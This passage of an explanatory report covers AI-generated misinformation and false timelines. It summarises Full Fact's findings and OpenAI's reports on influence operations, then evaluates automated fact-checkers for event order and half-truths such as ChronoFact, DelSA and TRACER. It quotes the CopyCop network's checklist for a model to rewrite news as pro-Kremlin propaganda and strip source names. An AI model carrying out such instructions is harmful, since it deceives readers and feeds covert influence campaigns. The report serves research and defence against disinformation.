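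*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, closely examines 112 items from January 2025 to March 2026, including videos, fabricated audio, altered images and false statements by chatbots. People in Britain saw these items tens of millions of times. The analysts judged that 94 of them, or 84%, left a substantively false or misleading impression, and that 46 could contribute to specific harms such as violence, fraud or damage to health. The report describes the collection as a snapshot, and because the items were already chosen as misinformation, the 84% can't be used to estimate how much AI content is misleading.

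Neither study measures whether chronologies are accurate. A detector of machine-written text gives an article the same score whether its dates are right or wrong, and Full Fact's eight fields of harm describe effects on people, not types of falsehood. The share of disinformation written by machines could therefore rise with or without a rise in false timelines.

### CopyCop's instructions

CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites that researchers link to Russia, has the largest reported output. A May 2024 investigation by the security company Recorded Future, summarised in Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, found the network publishing more than 19,000 articles a month. The sites used AI to copy, translate and edit reports from mainstream outlets for readers in the United States, Britain and France. CopyCop shared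 infrastructure with DC Weekly, the source of the articles that the 880 Americans read in the *Generative propaganda* experiment.

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues studied the network's later work in France. They collected 2,646 articles that 84 of its sites published between December 2024 and December 2025, and compared them with 2,385 articles from the ordinary French press. The network's articles were vaguer and more negative, and 11% of their sentences contained quotations, versus 32% in the press.

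The operators carelessly published text meant for the model's user, such as notes about what the original article did or didn't mention. The researchers found such text on 50 of the 84 sites and flagged 238 articles in total, about 9% of the collection. One article included a model-generated checklist indicating that ten instructions had been followed.

That checklist is unusually good evidence of intent because it records what someone asked a model to do. The instructions were to extract the original article, rewrite it in French, make it different while keeping its essence and characters, add no new people, and remove any mention of other media. The model also had to condemn President Macron, President Zelensky and the Ukrainian military, write positively about Vladimir Putin, and emphasise France's economic problems if the article mentioned them.

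None of the ten instructions concerns dates or the order of events. A model that followed them would, if anything, keep the original chronology, since it was supposed to preserve the essence of a real news report and turn it into propaganda by adding opinions that framed the events. The instruction to remove mentions of other media could still make the dates harder to check, because readers would not have the names of the sources to look up.

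A single checklist can't represent every article, and the wider campaign also spread invented stories. Rewriting on this scale could also reorder events by accident, as Barik and colleagues' model did. If this happened in one article in a thousand, a network publishing 19,000 articles a month would publish 19 such articles in that time. Icard and colleagues didn't look for these errors, but they have released their collection of articles. Because many of the articles are rewrites, a researcher could match them with the originals and count how often the dates or the order changed.

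The network apparently runs its own models. Recorded Future's analysts attributed the articles to uncensored versions of Llama 3, Meta's freely downloadable family of models. The candidates they named have 8 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Icard and colleagues tested the attribution by asking seven models to rewrite the articles, expecting a model to change less in text that it or a closely related model had written. The results supported the attribution to Llama 3 and suggested that the operators had also used models from the French company Mistral. A large propaganda operation has therefore managed with models that are probably poor at temporal reasoning, presumably because its work requires little of it.

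### Influence operations that OpenAI has reported

AI companies can see what a user asked for, which fact-checkers usually can't. If someone told ChatGPT to move a minister's resignation to before a scandal, OpenAI could find the request in its records. Its reports on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) are therefore a sensible place to look for deliberate false timelines.

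OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes operations that mostly falsified who was speaking. One user, probably in Russia, used OpenAI's models to write long articles about African politics. Many appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. The user said that one article, which proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. A second operation defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, using Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets and batches of comments that made his support look bigger. OpenAI reports no false dates or reordered events in either case.

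OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns in which users who were probably in China asked ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons. Some were about data centres raising electricity bills, and others were about American tariffs. The posts about electricity appeared beside links to genuine news stories. The comments were a sentence or two long, which left little room for a chronology, true or false, and most got little or no response.

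The documented case closest to a false timeline is in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website attributed to experts and dated between September 2025 and May 2026, and found that 34 were copies. One, on migration, was dated 21 January 2026 and attributed to an Australian professor of food science. The Migration Policy Institute had published the original in April 2025 under its real authors' names.

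The analysis was nine months out of date, but it was dated January 2026, so a reader would assume that the author knew about everything that had happened up to then. The purpose was probably just to make the institute look busy. Putting a new date on an old text doesn't take a language model, and OpenAI found that its models hadn't written the website's articles.

These reports also give some support to Simon and colleagues' doubts about the importance of supply. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and that the posting account's popularity probably mattered more than the use of AI. The articles by "Godsin" did reach real news sites, but because "Godsin" got editors to publish them rather than because they were especially well written.

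OpenAI sees only part of what these groups do. Its report *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that used other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube. The user behind the Godsin articles asked ChatGPT for prompts to give to Google's Gemini. Anthropic and Google publish their own misuse reports, but each company has only part of the record when an operator moves between services, and none of it when the operator runs a downloaded model, as CopyCop apparently does. OpenAI also describes a large Chinese effort, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that relied on models it ran on its own machines.

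As OpenAI describes them, none of the five operations from 2026 discussed here depended on a false order of events. This is only weak evidence that false timelines are rare. Even if 45% of all operations used them, a random sample of five would contain none about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The sample also isn't random, because OpenAI finds people who use its own service and whose behaviour looks suspicious, such as asking in Russian for comments that hide any sign of a Russian author. Someone who supplies false dates and asks for help with a timeline of a local scandal looks much like a journalist or a student.

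## Checking a single claim against dated evidence

Anyone who doubts a chronology can compare it with dated records, and researchers have been trying to automate this for several years. Most started with single claims of a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues addressed whole articles only in 2026, with ChronoFake.

An automatic fact-checker usually searches for evidence, then classifies the claim as supported, refuted or undecided. Dates can improve the search by ruling out reports from the wrong period, but the program also has to check the order of events.

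### Adding dates to fact-checking

Allein, Saelens and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Temporal Reasoning for Evidence-Based Fact-Checking*, gave a program the publication dates of claims and evidence, along with any dates mentioned in the text, including vague ones such as "mid-September". The program measured how many days each date fell before or after the claim's publication. It then put the date in one of about 20 bands, which were narrow around that day and wider further away, and learned from examples how much weight to give each band.

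The researchers trained and tested the program on nearly 35,000 real claims from 26 fact-checking sites. Using dates raised the macro-F1 of a small network called a BiLSTM from 32.4 to 47.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. A stronger language model, RoBERTa, went from 55.3 to 57.4, a gain no larger than the variation between runs.

A search engine supplied the evidence after the fact-checkers had reached their verdicts, so some of it may have repeated them. Allein and colleagues also found that pieces of evidence from the same band of dates tended to push the program towards the same verdict. The program may have learned that articles from certain days tend to accompany false claims, rather than how to work out what happened when. It never stated an order of events, so nobody could check its reasoning.

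*Evidence-Based Temporal Fact Verification* (Barik, Hsu and Lee, 2024) describes TACV, a program that splits a claim into events and searches for evidence close to each one in both meaning and time. One false test claim was that the manga artist Osamu Tezuka practised drawing as a young child in 2000. An older program found sentences about his work and his childhood drawing, but couldn't determine whether the claim was true. TACV also found that he died in 1989, which contradicts the claim.

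A language model then judges each event separately. One refuted event refutes the whole claim, and the claim counts as supported only if all its events are supported. On claims about time from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, TACV was right 83.3% of the time and the best older method 72.2%. Every score reported for this test is a multiple of 1/36, so the test may have had only 36 claims, in which case TACV got four more right than the older method. The evidence came from a web search, and for one claim it included a statement that the politician who made the claim "is correct", so TACV may sometimes have copied a fact-checker's answer.

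Judging events separately also ignores their order. One test claim was that the Israeli academic Yossi Yona began a PhD and became a professor before he joined the Left Camp of Israel party. TACV found support for all three events and passed the claim, but Yona joined the party while he was at university, before the other two events. This is the same error as in the Schiff case.

### ChronoFact, step by step

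Barik and colleagues then built ChronoFact, which checks both the events in a claim and their order. Suppose it received this false claim about the invented dam: "The engineer reported a crack, the dam burst, and then the council approved the repairs."

1. The program finds relevant documents and splits both the claim and the evidence into events, each with its date if it has one. The claim about the dam contains three.
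2. It scores how well each event in the claim matches each event in the evidence. It compares the two events as wholes, then word by word, then by date, and averages the three similarities. A report of a crack in some other year might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6, and so rank below the right report.
3. A classifier takes the best matches for each event and estimates the probability that they support it, refute it or leave it undecided. All three events at the dam really happened, so all three should pass.
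4. A GPT model sorts the claim's events by time and does the same for the most relevant evidence. A second classifier compares the two sequences and estimates the probability that they agree. Here they should disagree, because the council voted a week before the burst.
5. A final classifier combines these results into a verdict on the whole claim.

The researchers also let the program learn how much weight to give each comparison in the second step, but this didn't improve on a plain average. A language model does the sorting in the fourth step, so ChronoFact should benefit as models get better at ordering events.

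### One low score is enough

ChronoFact treats a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every event in it and the order of those events. It treats the claim as refuted if the evidence refutes any event or the order, and as undecided in all other cases.

The classifiers produce probabilities, so the researchers needed a version of the rule that works with numbers between 0 and 1:

support = the lowest support score among the events and the order

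refutation = the highest refutation score among the events and the order

undecided = 1 − support − refutation

Suppose the three events at the dam each have a support score of 0.9 and their order has a support score of 0.2. The claim's support score is the minimum of these, 0.2. The order classifier has only two possible answers, so the order's refutation score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which becomes the refutation score for the whole claim.

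Averaging the four support scores would give 0.725, and the false chronology would pass. Multiplying them would give about 0.15, low enough to reject the claim too, but multiplication penalises long claims. A claim with five events and an order, each scored 0.9, would score 0.53 although nothing is wrong with any of them, whereas the minimum would still be 0.9.

If the program finds no evidence for one true event and gives it a support score of 0.1, taking the minimum lowers the whole claim's score to 0.1. Most of the remaining probability should go to "undecided", though, which is a reasonable answer when evidence is missing.

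ChronoFact applies this rule only during training. Training penalizes the final classifier for departing from the rule's result, with a weight of 0.3, and for departing from the known labels, with a weight of 0.7. After training, the classifier doesn't have to follow the rule. In the example, training pushes its output towards 0.2, but the actual output could be higher or lower.

### Claims made by rearranging facts

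To train ChronoFact, Barik and colleagues made tens of thousands of claims that put events in an order known to be right or wrong. They took the events from Wikidata, a public database that records, for example, when a footballer joined and left each club. They sorted the dated facts about one subject by date, picked several at random and had a GPT model turn each into a sentence. For a true claim, they joined the sentences in the right order with "and then". For a false one, they rearranged the sentences first. The GPT model then polished the wording.

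The collection, ChronoClaims, has 47,528 claims with three to five events each, and about half of the claims give no dates. Two people compared a sample of 500 with the true timelines, and their judgments matched the generated labels 96.8% and 97% of the time. Most of the mismatches came from the polishing, which sometimes reversed the order of events, as with the priest Nasrallah Peter Sfeir. These figures measure label quality, but they also suggest that a person with the timeline can judge nearly all of these claims correctly.

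The table gives macro-F1 on the test claims.

| Method | Overall | Three events | Four events | Five events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoFact | 85.49 | 86.33 | 85.55 | 84.86 |
| TACV | 63.42 | 67.45 | 63.02 | 61.81 |
| GPT-4o | 61.93 | 70.06 | 57.65 | 55.51 |
| Method of Allein and colleagues | 58.34 | 63.86 | 61.52 | 51.15 |

ChronoFact's score hardly changed as claims got longer, while GPT-4o's fell by more than 14 points. GPT-4o was right 62% of the time, but always answering "supported" would have been right about 58% of the time. On claims with five events, GPT-4o was right 56% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering "supported".

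The comparison favors ChronoFact, which was trained on 40,249 claims made by the same process as the test claims, while GPT-4o was given no examples. When the researchers removed the order classifier, ChronoFact's score fell 8.6 points to 76.88, which cut its lead over TACV from 22 points to 13. The final classifier still received the sorted events in that test. Training on similar claims probably explains a good part of the remaining lead.

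Barik and colleagues also examined 50 of ChronoFact's wrong answers and attributed 41 to missing dates in the claims. If those 50 are typical, ChronoFact was wrong on about one in four undated claims but only one in 20 dated ones. The dated claims may have been too easy. If the sentences kept their dates when the researchers rearranged them, a false claim would read something like "She joined the ministry in 2010 and then entered parliament in 2006", and a program could reject it without any evidence.

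### What the rearranged facts leave out

Wikidata is a good source of data on careers and club memberships, but false chronologies in the news are much more often about what officials knew, who met whom and when a document became public. Each claim in ChronoClaims is also about a single subject, whereas Trump's claim about Schiff involved two people and a document.

The evidence is also unusually clean. ChronoFact checked these claims against the database the researchers had used to write them, so a relevant, dated fact always existed. A fact-checker working on last week's news may have only three newspaper reports, which disagree about the day, and no record of a private meeting.

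For the same reason, ChronoClaims has no undecided claims, which are hard to judge. TACV's tests use existing claims with changed dates, and some are mislabelled. A claim that the model Ashley Graham was on a magazine cover in 2018 was labelled refuted because the evidence put her on the covers of British and American *Vogue* in 2017. She could have been on another cover in 2018, so the right label was "undecided".

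Dates that give only the year cause a similar problem. One claim labeled true in ChronoClaims is that the footballer Davie Dodds moved to Neuchâtel Xamax and finally played for Aberdeen. The evidence printed in the paper lists him at Xamax in 1986 and at Aberdeen from 1986 to 1989, which doesn't strictly establish which club he joined first. In news stories, a difference of a day or even a few hours can matter.

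Perhaps the most important thing ChronoClaims lacks is motive. A program shuffled its events at random, so most of the false claims wouldn't mislead anyone about anything important. A propagandist would choose the one change that makes somebody look guilty and leave the rest alone. That may be harder to detect than a thorough shuffle because most of the order is still right. ChronoClaims also contains no deliberate omissions or forecasts presented as fact, so a high score reflects an ability to detect only one of the six ways to falsify the dam's history.

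### Claims that people really made

Barik and colleagues also tested ChronoFact on T-QuanTemp, a set of 6,080 real claims that refer to time. ChronoFact scored 65.67, GPT-4o 53.12 and TACV 49.69. ChronoFact's accuracy was 70%, compared with 63% for GPT-4o and about 57% for always answering "refuted".

Removing the order classifier lowered ChronoFact's score on real claims by only 1.3 points. Most of these claims probably don't depend on the order of events, since many are about figures for a particular year or period. ChronoFact's lead on real claims is therefore weak evidence that its check on order works outside the synthetic collection.

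GPT-4o, released in 2024, is far behind current models. A leading model of late 2026 would very likely do better on ChronoClaims, given how well GPT-5 could already put presidents in chronological order. But newer models have trouble with other kinds of claim about time. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) collected 304 real claims from 41 fact-checking organisations. Checking each claim requires statistics from several years. The models had to find the relevant figures among 400 sets of annual data, choose the right years and reach one of four verdicts.

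Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 63.57% of the test's 280 claims and GPT-5.2 on 62.86%, a difference of two claims. Always answering "refuted" would have been right about 54% of the time.

Many of the errors began with the choice of evidence. The researchers scored this choice by multiplying two numbers, one for picking the right data sets and one for how much the chosen years overlapped with those human annotators picked. Gemini scored highest, at 27.87 out of 100.

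A model can reach the wrong verdict even when its data cover all but one of the relevant years. In 2021, the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, made a claim about the country's emissions and economic growth since 1990. Gemini checked it against data from 1990 to 2019 and found support. The annotators used data from 1990 to 2020, as the original fact-checkers had, because figures that stop in 2019 leave out the pandemic's effect on the economy. This is a version of the misleading starting point in which the end date misleads instead, and no event is out of order.

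*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest task that also uses real claims of this kind, with about 14,000 numerical and temporal claims in English, Spanish and Arabic. For each training claim, contestants get 20 attempted answers from GPT-4o mini, a small older model, and they must build a program that picks the best reasoning. The organisers cite recent findings that language models still have more trouble with numerical claims than with others.

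### Right verdicts from the wrong evidence

More recent models do much better when told exactly which records count. *Testimony from Timelines* (He, Subbalakshmi and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,166 reports of suspected side effects to test claims about which symptoms tend to come first after a COVID vaccine. One claim was that pain usually comes before asthenia (weakness) after the Moderna vaccine. Of the 30 reports that mention both, 18 put pain first, four put asthenia first and eight put them at the same stage.

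The researchers ignore ties, which leaves 18 reports out of 22. Coin flips would produce a result at least that one-sided only about 0.2% of the time, so the claim is supported. A program that included the ties in the total would have 18 out of 30, which coin flips would equal or exceed 18% of the time, so it would have to return "insufficient evidence". The claim's wording doesn't make clear which total to use.

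Without the rules, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 86.7% of the claims correctly and GPT-5.6 judged 87.2% correctly. With the rules, they scored 100% and 98.4%. The models could evidently handle the order of events, and most of their mistakes came from not knowing the researchers' conventions. But the test was much easier than checking the news, because the claims came from templates and the models received tidy timelines in a database.

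Without the rules, about 13% of Opus 5.5's correct verdicts and 9% of GPT-5.6's rested on the wrong set of reports. An editor can't safely publish a verdict with the wrong sources attached, even if the verdict is correct. *TEMPO* (2026) makes a related criticism of other tests of temporal reasoning, which score only the final answer and so don't penalise a system for using evidence from the wrong period.

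Search programs contribute to the problem because they mostly ignore the order of events. For *Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?*, Eirew, Avisar and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 queries, each describing a sequence of events such as a storm, a flood and an evacuation, and searched about 6,000 disaster reports for matches. An old method that only counts matching words did at least as well as newer methods that compare meanings. Telling the newer methods to pay attention to order did not consistently improve their results.

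The researchers then tried matching the events in sequence. Suppose a query describes a crack, then a vote, then a burst, and a report describes the same events but puts the burst before the vote. If each event matches its counterpart with a score of 0.9, a program that ignores order gives the report 2.7. A program that must keep the query's order can match only two of the events, so it gives the report 1.8 minus a penalty for the third.

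This requirement raised one program's score from 0.55 to 0.70, on a measure that is 1 if a correct report always comes first in the results and 0.5 if it always comes second. A stronger program scored 0.69 without the requirement but did worse on other measures. Disaster reports tend to describe events in the order they happened, so the method might need more help with news articles, which often don't.

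Searching by order is risky for fact-checkers because it favours evidence that agrees with the claim. Barik and colleagues give an example in which Israel attacked Hamas in November 2023, January 2024 and August 2024. ChronoFact correctly supports a claim about the third attack because it picks the one that fits the claim's order, where a cruder program might pick an earlier attack and reject the claim. But the same preference can make a false claim look true. If the council had also approved money for emergency shelters four days after the dam burst, a search for a vote after the burst would find that one. The program would need more than the dates to tell that it was a different vote.

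## Checking the order of events across a whole article

A news article may describe a dozen events, date only a few of them and mention them in any order, so a program that checks its chronology must first infer the order the article gives them. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published DelSA, a detector for this task, and tested it on ChronoFake, their collection of articles about real events.

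### Why separate checks fail

Wang and colleagues want to prevent a failure they call the "evidence coherence trap", in which a program finds support for each event separately, as in the Schiff case, but never compares the order of the events.

Dating errors are harder to avoid when similar events recur, because a search may return a genuine report from the wrong period. A program that takes its date from that report will misplace the event on the timeline, which may then agree with a false article or contradict a true one.

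The program needs the right reports to find the order of events, but knowing the order would help it pick those reports. DelSA therefore makes a provisional timeline and uses it to reconsider its sources.

### ChronoFake

Wang and colleagues built their test articles from Wikipedia. They broke pages into statements about single events, worked out a date for each one and sorted the events connected with the same person, place or organisation. From these sequences they generated three kinds of article:

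- 10,390 true articles that tell the events in the order they happened
- 10,391 true articles with flashbacks, which might open with a late event and then go back, but which keep the real order clear
- 9,925 false articles that assert a wrong order

The researchers made false articles by reversing nearby events, inserting an event from another time or otherwise rearranging the sequence. They rearranged only events linked by a shared name and fairly close dates, because a random shuffle would have produced incoherent stories that were easy to spot. They also kept each page's events in a single part of the collection, so a detector couldn't do well on the test articles by memorizing sequences during training.

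The flashbacks are meant to expose detectors that label every article told out of order as false. Such a detector would be wrong about every flashback and right about every other article, for an accuracy of 66.2%. Calling every article true would do slightly better, at 67.7%. Without the flashbacks, a detector that only checked whether events were told in order could get every article right.

Wang and colleagues filtered out articles with unclear dates or incoherent stories, but they don't report having people check a sample of the labels. Some labels may therefore be wrong because the model changed the order of events while writing, as happened with Barik and colleagues' artificial claims. DelSA also searches Wikipedia for evidence, so nearly every event should have a dated source, as in ChronoClaims.

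### DelSA, step by step

1. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, lists the events that a program could check. Separately, it infers the order the article asserts, using dates and words such as "before" and "earlier".
2. DelSA searches for each event. It looks for passages that have a similar meaning and contain the same names, then ranks the sentences in them, partly by whether they help to date the event. The top sentence becomes the provisional evidence, and any date in it becomes the event's provisional date.
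3. The language model gives each candidate sentence six scores. These cover whether the sentence describes the same action, whether the people in it have the same roles, how relevant it is overall, whether its context concerns the event directly, whether the timing fits, and whether it is direct evidence or only background. A small network combines the scores and picks one sentence for each event.
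4. DelSA sorts the events by the dates in the chosen sentences.
5. It subtracts each event's place in the article's order from its place in the evidence-based order. A classifier uses these differences, along with the text of the events and the evidence, to decide whether the article is true.

In the third step, the language model also uses a rulebook for choosing evidence, which DelSA compiles during training. Each time DelSA changes its evidence for a training article, it checks whether its verdict has changed. It saves changes that correct a wrong verdict as examples to follow, and changes that make a correct verdict wrong as warnings. If the verdict stays wrong, DelSA tries again, for up to five rounds. After each pass through the training articles, the language model turns the examples and warnings into general rules.

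The language model scores how well a sentence's timing fits by looking at both the order the article asserts and the provisional timeline. If the article is false, its order may steer the model towards evidence that agrees with it. The same can happen when a program searches by order. Training should discourage such choices because they lead to wrong verdicts, but Wang and colleagues don't measure how often they still happen.

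### The Ebor post office

In the paper's main example, a false article puts the opening of the post office in Ebor after its closure and reopening.

| Event | Date in evidence | Place in evidence-based order | Place in article's order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 1868 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Closed | 1869 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Reopened | 1910 | 3 | 2 | +1 |

The article misplaces only the opening, but putting it last shifts each of the other events by one position. This reverses two of the three pairs, because the opening now comes after both the closure and the reopening. The closure and the reopening are still in the right order, so a checker who compared only those two dates would find nothing wrong.

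A nonzero difference doesn't prove that an article is false, because DelSA may have misread the article or chosen the wrong source. The classifier therefore learns from labelled articles how much weight to give the differences, rather than applying a fixed rule. This lets it tolerate some bad evidence, but also lets it rely on other clues.

The full example has a fourth event, residents gaining access to postal services, which also belongs in 1868. DelSA first judged the article true, when it had found only loosely related sources on post office closures in the region, the reopening of a rural post office and access to postal services in general. Over several rounds, it found that the post office had closed in 1869 and reopened in 1910, then that it had first opened on 2 March 1868, and it changed its verdict.

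All of this happened during training, when DelSA could compare its verdict with the correct label and kept trying because the verdict was wrong. A new article has no label, so DelSA chooses its evidence in a single pass with a fixed rulebook. The example is therefore a poor guide to how well DelSA would recover from bad sources when checking new articles.

### How much of the score comes from checking order?

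The table compares DelSA with five of the twelve older methods that Wang and colleagues tested on ChronoFake.

| Method | What it uses | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DelSA | Article, evidence and order of events | 0.892 | 0.893 |
| DRES | Article only | 0.819 | 0.818 |
| ARG | Article and a language model's reasoning about it | 0.811 | 0.813 |
| BERT | Article only | 0.797 | 0.765 |
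| MUSER | Article and evidence | 0.765 | 0.717 |
| HAN | Article only | 0.672 | 0.540 |
| Always answering "true" | Nothing | 0.677 | 0.546 |

DelSA made about 40% fewer errors than DRES, the best of the older methods. HAN, at the low end of the table, got exactly the scores a program would get by calling every article true if 67.2% of the test articles were true. dEFEND's scores fit the same pattern with 68.1% true articles, so the two methods may have been tested on slightly different articles.

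DRES's score is the most troubling because DRES never looks anything up, so something in the text must help it identify the false articles. Recognising flashbacks isn't enough to explain the score. If the test articles had the same mix as the whole collection, DRES must have been right about at least 73% of the other articles, even if it got every flashback right. Always answering "true" would be right about only 51% of those.

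The text alone can sometimes give readers good reason to doubt an article, for example if it says a post office closed before it first opened. But a competent deceiver would avoid impossible sequences, and Trump's version of the Schiff story was possible.

Other clues may come from the way Wang and colleagues generated the articles. For example, they don't mention any false articles written as flashbacks, so words like "earlier" may indicate truth in ChronoFake even though they don't in real news. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) deals with a similar problem in tests of truthfulness. Its instructions for rewriting the test answers forbid using a stock sentence pattern in the false answers or putting a semicolon in every false answer.

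DelSA's classifier also reads the text of the events, so it could be using some of the same clues. Wang and colleagues separately removed the agent that updates the evidence, the rulebook, the network that combines the six scores, and the final classifier. Each removal lowered DelSA's score. But they never removed just the evidence or just the comparison of orders, so their results don't show how much either contributes.

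In a harder test, Wang and colleagues trained the detector only on two older collections of true and fake news, PolitiFact and GossipCop. DelSA does about as well as the best older methods on those collections, but after this training its accuracy on ChronoFake fell to 0.697, two percentage points above always answering "true". The accuracy of DRES fell to 0.664, slightly below that baseline.

Even DelSA's two-point lead over the base rate is doubtful. A detector can beat the base rate here only if most of the articles it flags as false really are false. Its weighted precision, which averages its precision on true and false articles according to how many there are of each, would then be at least 0.677² + 0.323 × 0.5, or about 0.62. The paper reports 0.535. Either one of the figures is wrong or the test set had a larger share of true articles than the whole collection, in which case always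 answering "true" would have beaten DelSA.

The drop doesn't prove that DelSA had been relying on wording. The older collections presumably contain few articles with a false order, so the classifier had little chance to learn what the differences in position mean. A fixed rule, such as flagging any article that reverses two well-dated events, wouldn't need training, but Wang and colleagues report no score for one.

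To test whether a detector compares the order of events or relies on the article's wording, researchers could leave a false article unchanged and edit the dates in the sources until the article's order becomes true. Only a detector that compares orders should then change its classification.

### Misleading accounts in the right order

Even a perfect comparison of the order of events would miss several ways to falsify the dam's history. If an account leaves out the council's vote or moves the engineer's report back by a year, every difference in order is still zero.

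When an event lasts for some time, ChronoFake places it by its starting date, so the true sequence records only which of two overlapping events started first. An article could wrongly imply that the first event ended before the second began and still match that sequence.

An account can also mislead by where it starts, even when its events are in the right order. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) discusses the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." Bills did rise while Barack Obama was president, but electricity prices had risen faster under his predecessor, George W. Bush. Starting with Obama makes a long trend look like the result of his policies, although the claim never states that they caused it.

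Logical checks have the same limitation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, acknowledges that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than the evidence supports. Splitting a claim into parts may also remove what it implies, even if each part remains true. For example, a checker who confirms the minister's dinner and the company's contract separately misses the hint of corruption created by mentioning them together.

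### Detecting half-truths

Tang and colleagues define a half-truth as an accurate claim that omits information that would make its implied conclusion much less plausible. Their program, TRACER, separates the evidence into facts the claim presents and facts it leaves out, then infers the conclusion the speaker wanted people to draw. It lists the assumptions behind that conclusion and uses a language model to judge, for each one, whether the conclusion would be less likely if the assumption were false. It then looks for omitted facts relevant to the assumptions that matter and reassesses the verdict.

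An existing fact-checking method had rated the claim about utility bills as true. TRACER inferred that the speaker was blaming Obama's policies, found the comparison with Bush and changed the verdict to half-true.

The researchers tested TRACER on 2,000 claims from PolitiFact, of which 93 were true, 406 half-true and 1,501 false. Adding TRACER to the existing method raised the share of half-truths it caught from 37.9% to 66.8%, and its F1 score for them from 44.4 to 60.5 out of 100. About 45% of the claims it labelled half-true were actually true or false. Overall accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 75% for always answering "false".

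TRACER also had an advantage that a newsroom wouldn't have, because professional fact-checkers had already found the missing context. Its evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, with the final ruling left out.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Debating the Unspoken*, made the task more realistic by requiring their program, RADAR, to search about 42,000 documents for its evidence. A language model then plays a politician who builds the best case for the claim, a scientist who looks for missing context, and a judge. The table shows how well RADAR did with GPT-4o mini.

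| Test | F1 on half-truths | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact claims, all evidence supplied | 61.1 | 83.6% |
| PolitiFact claims, evidence from search | 56.5 | 77.7% |
| AVeriTeC, a different set of claims | 23.8 | 74.1% |

With search, RADAR's overall accuracy on the PolitiFact claims was less than three percentage points higher than always answering "false" would score. Its low F1 on AVeriTeC suggests that it is worse at finding half-truths in other collections.

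One of RADAR's successes involved a missing date. The claim said that Wladimir Klitschko, the Ukrainian former boxer, had auctioned his 1996 Olympic medal to raise money for the children of Ukraine. He did, but in 2012. Without the date, readers might assume he sold it in response to the war that began in 2022. A single model and a debate between an advocate and a critic both labeled the claim true, while RADAR labeled it half-true. DelSA's comparison would not help here, because a claim about one event has no order to check.

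RADAR often overlooks dates that a claim includes. In 28 of 50 reviewed errors, it missed an explicit limit in the claim, such as a date, a percentage range or the group of people concerned.

RADAR also raises false alarms, because a program that looks for missing context can nearly always find some. When it used a small Qwen model instead of GPT-4o mini, it labelled 31 of the 93 true claims as half-true.

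Explaining how a message misleads is harder still. In *RCMN* (2026), models given only a claim and its context could often predict how readers would interpret the claim. They were much less reliable at identifying what made it misleading, especially when the cause was omitted information or material taken out of its original setting.

A program can find omissions more easily if it has something specific to compare a text with. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared news previews, each a headline and a picture, with the full articles they linked to. They collected 6,000 factually correct previews, half of them misleading because of what they left out. Two language models had to agree on each label, which excluded borderline cases and probably made the test easier.

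On 1,000 test previews, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and the researchers' own OMGuard, with 8 billion, both had an accuracy of 0.86. OMGuard caught more of the misleading previews (88%, against 76% for the Qwen model) but also wrongly flagged more of the others (16%, against 4%). Missing background accounted for 67% of the misleading previews, and misleading hints about cause or timing were much rarer.

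A program like this might have flagged the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination, since the article itself said the cause of death was uncertain. It couldn't detect that an article about the dam had left out the council's vote, because it would need another source for that fact.

*Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks a text for missing facts. The program finds the three most similar mainstream articles from the previous seven days. A small language model then describes in a short phrase any fact that these articles contain and the text leaves out. A classifier uses these phrases to decide whether the text is misinformation. An earlier program, from *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), also compares a text with other coverage but records only the kind of omission, not the missing fact.

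The newer program had a macro-F1 of 0.786 on English texts and 0.887 on Chinese ones. The earlier program scored 0.761 and 0.859, and BERT, which used only the text, scored 0.711 and 0.785.

These results are only weak evidence about omissions in long articles. The English texts averaged about 1.4 sentences, and the labels cover misinformation of every kind, so many of the false texts may not have omitted anything important. The program scored 0.742 on the English texts even without the other reports, so much of its performance comes from something other than finding omissions. Its seven-day limit is also short for a chronology. If an article about the dam came out on 17 May, a report from 9 May on the council's vote would be too old, and the program could find the vote only in later coverage that mentioned it.

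## Checking when a text was published and whether AI wrote it

Programs that check a chronology rely on the dates of their sources, but anyone who runs a website can change the date on a page. Comparing the order of events wouldn't expose the backdated blog post that "predicted" the dam burst of 16 May, because every event in the post might be real and in the right order. A checker would need evidence about the document itself.

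### Post numbers

Heppell, Bontcheva and Scarton (2023), in *Analysing State-Backed Propaganda Websites*, found evidence of backdating on Reliable Recent News and War on Fakes, two sites that Russian embassies had promoted. They downloaded 3,447 articles in a total of 14,053 language versions. Both sites used WordPress, a common program for running websites. Its users can give a post any date, but WordPress numbers posts in the order they were created, and changing the date doesn't change the number. If a post has a higher number than posts dated after it, someone has probably backdated it.

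Suppose the blog about the dam has four posts, listed here by the date each one displays.

| Displayed date | Post number | Subject |
|---|---|---|
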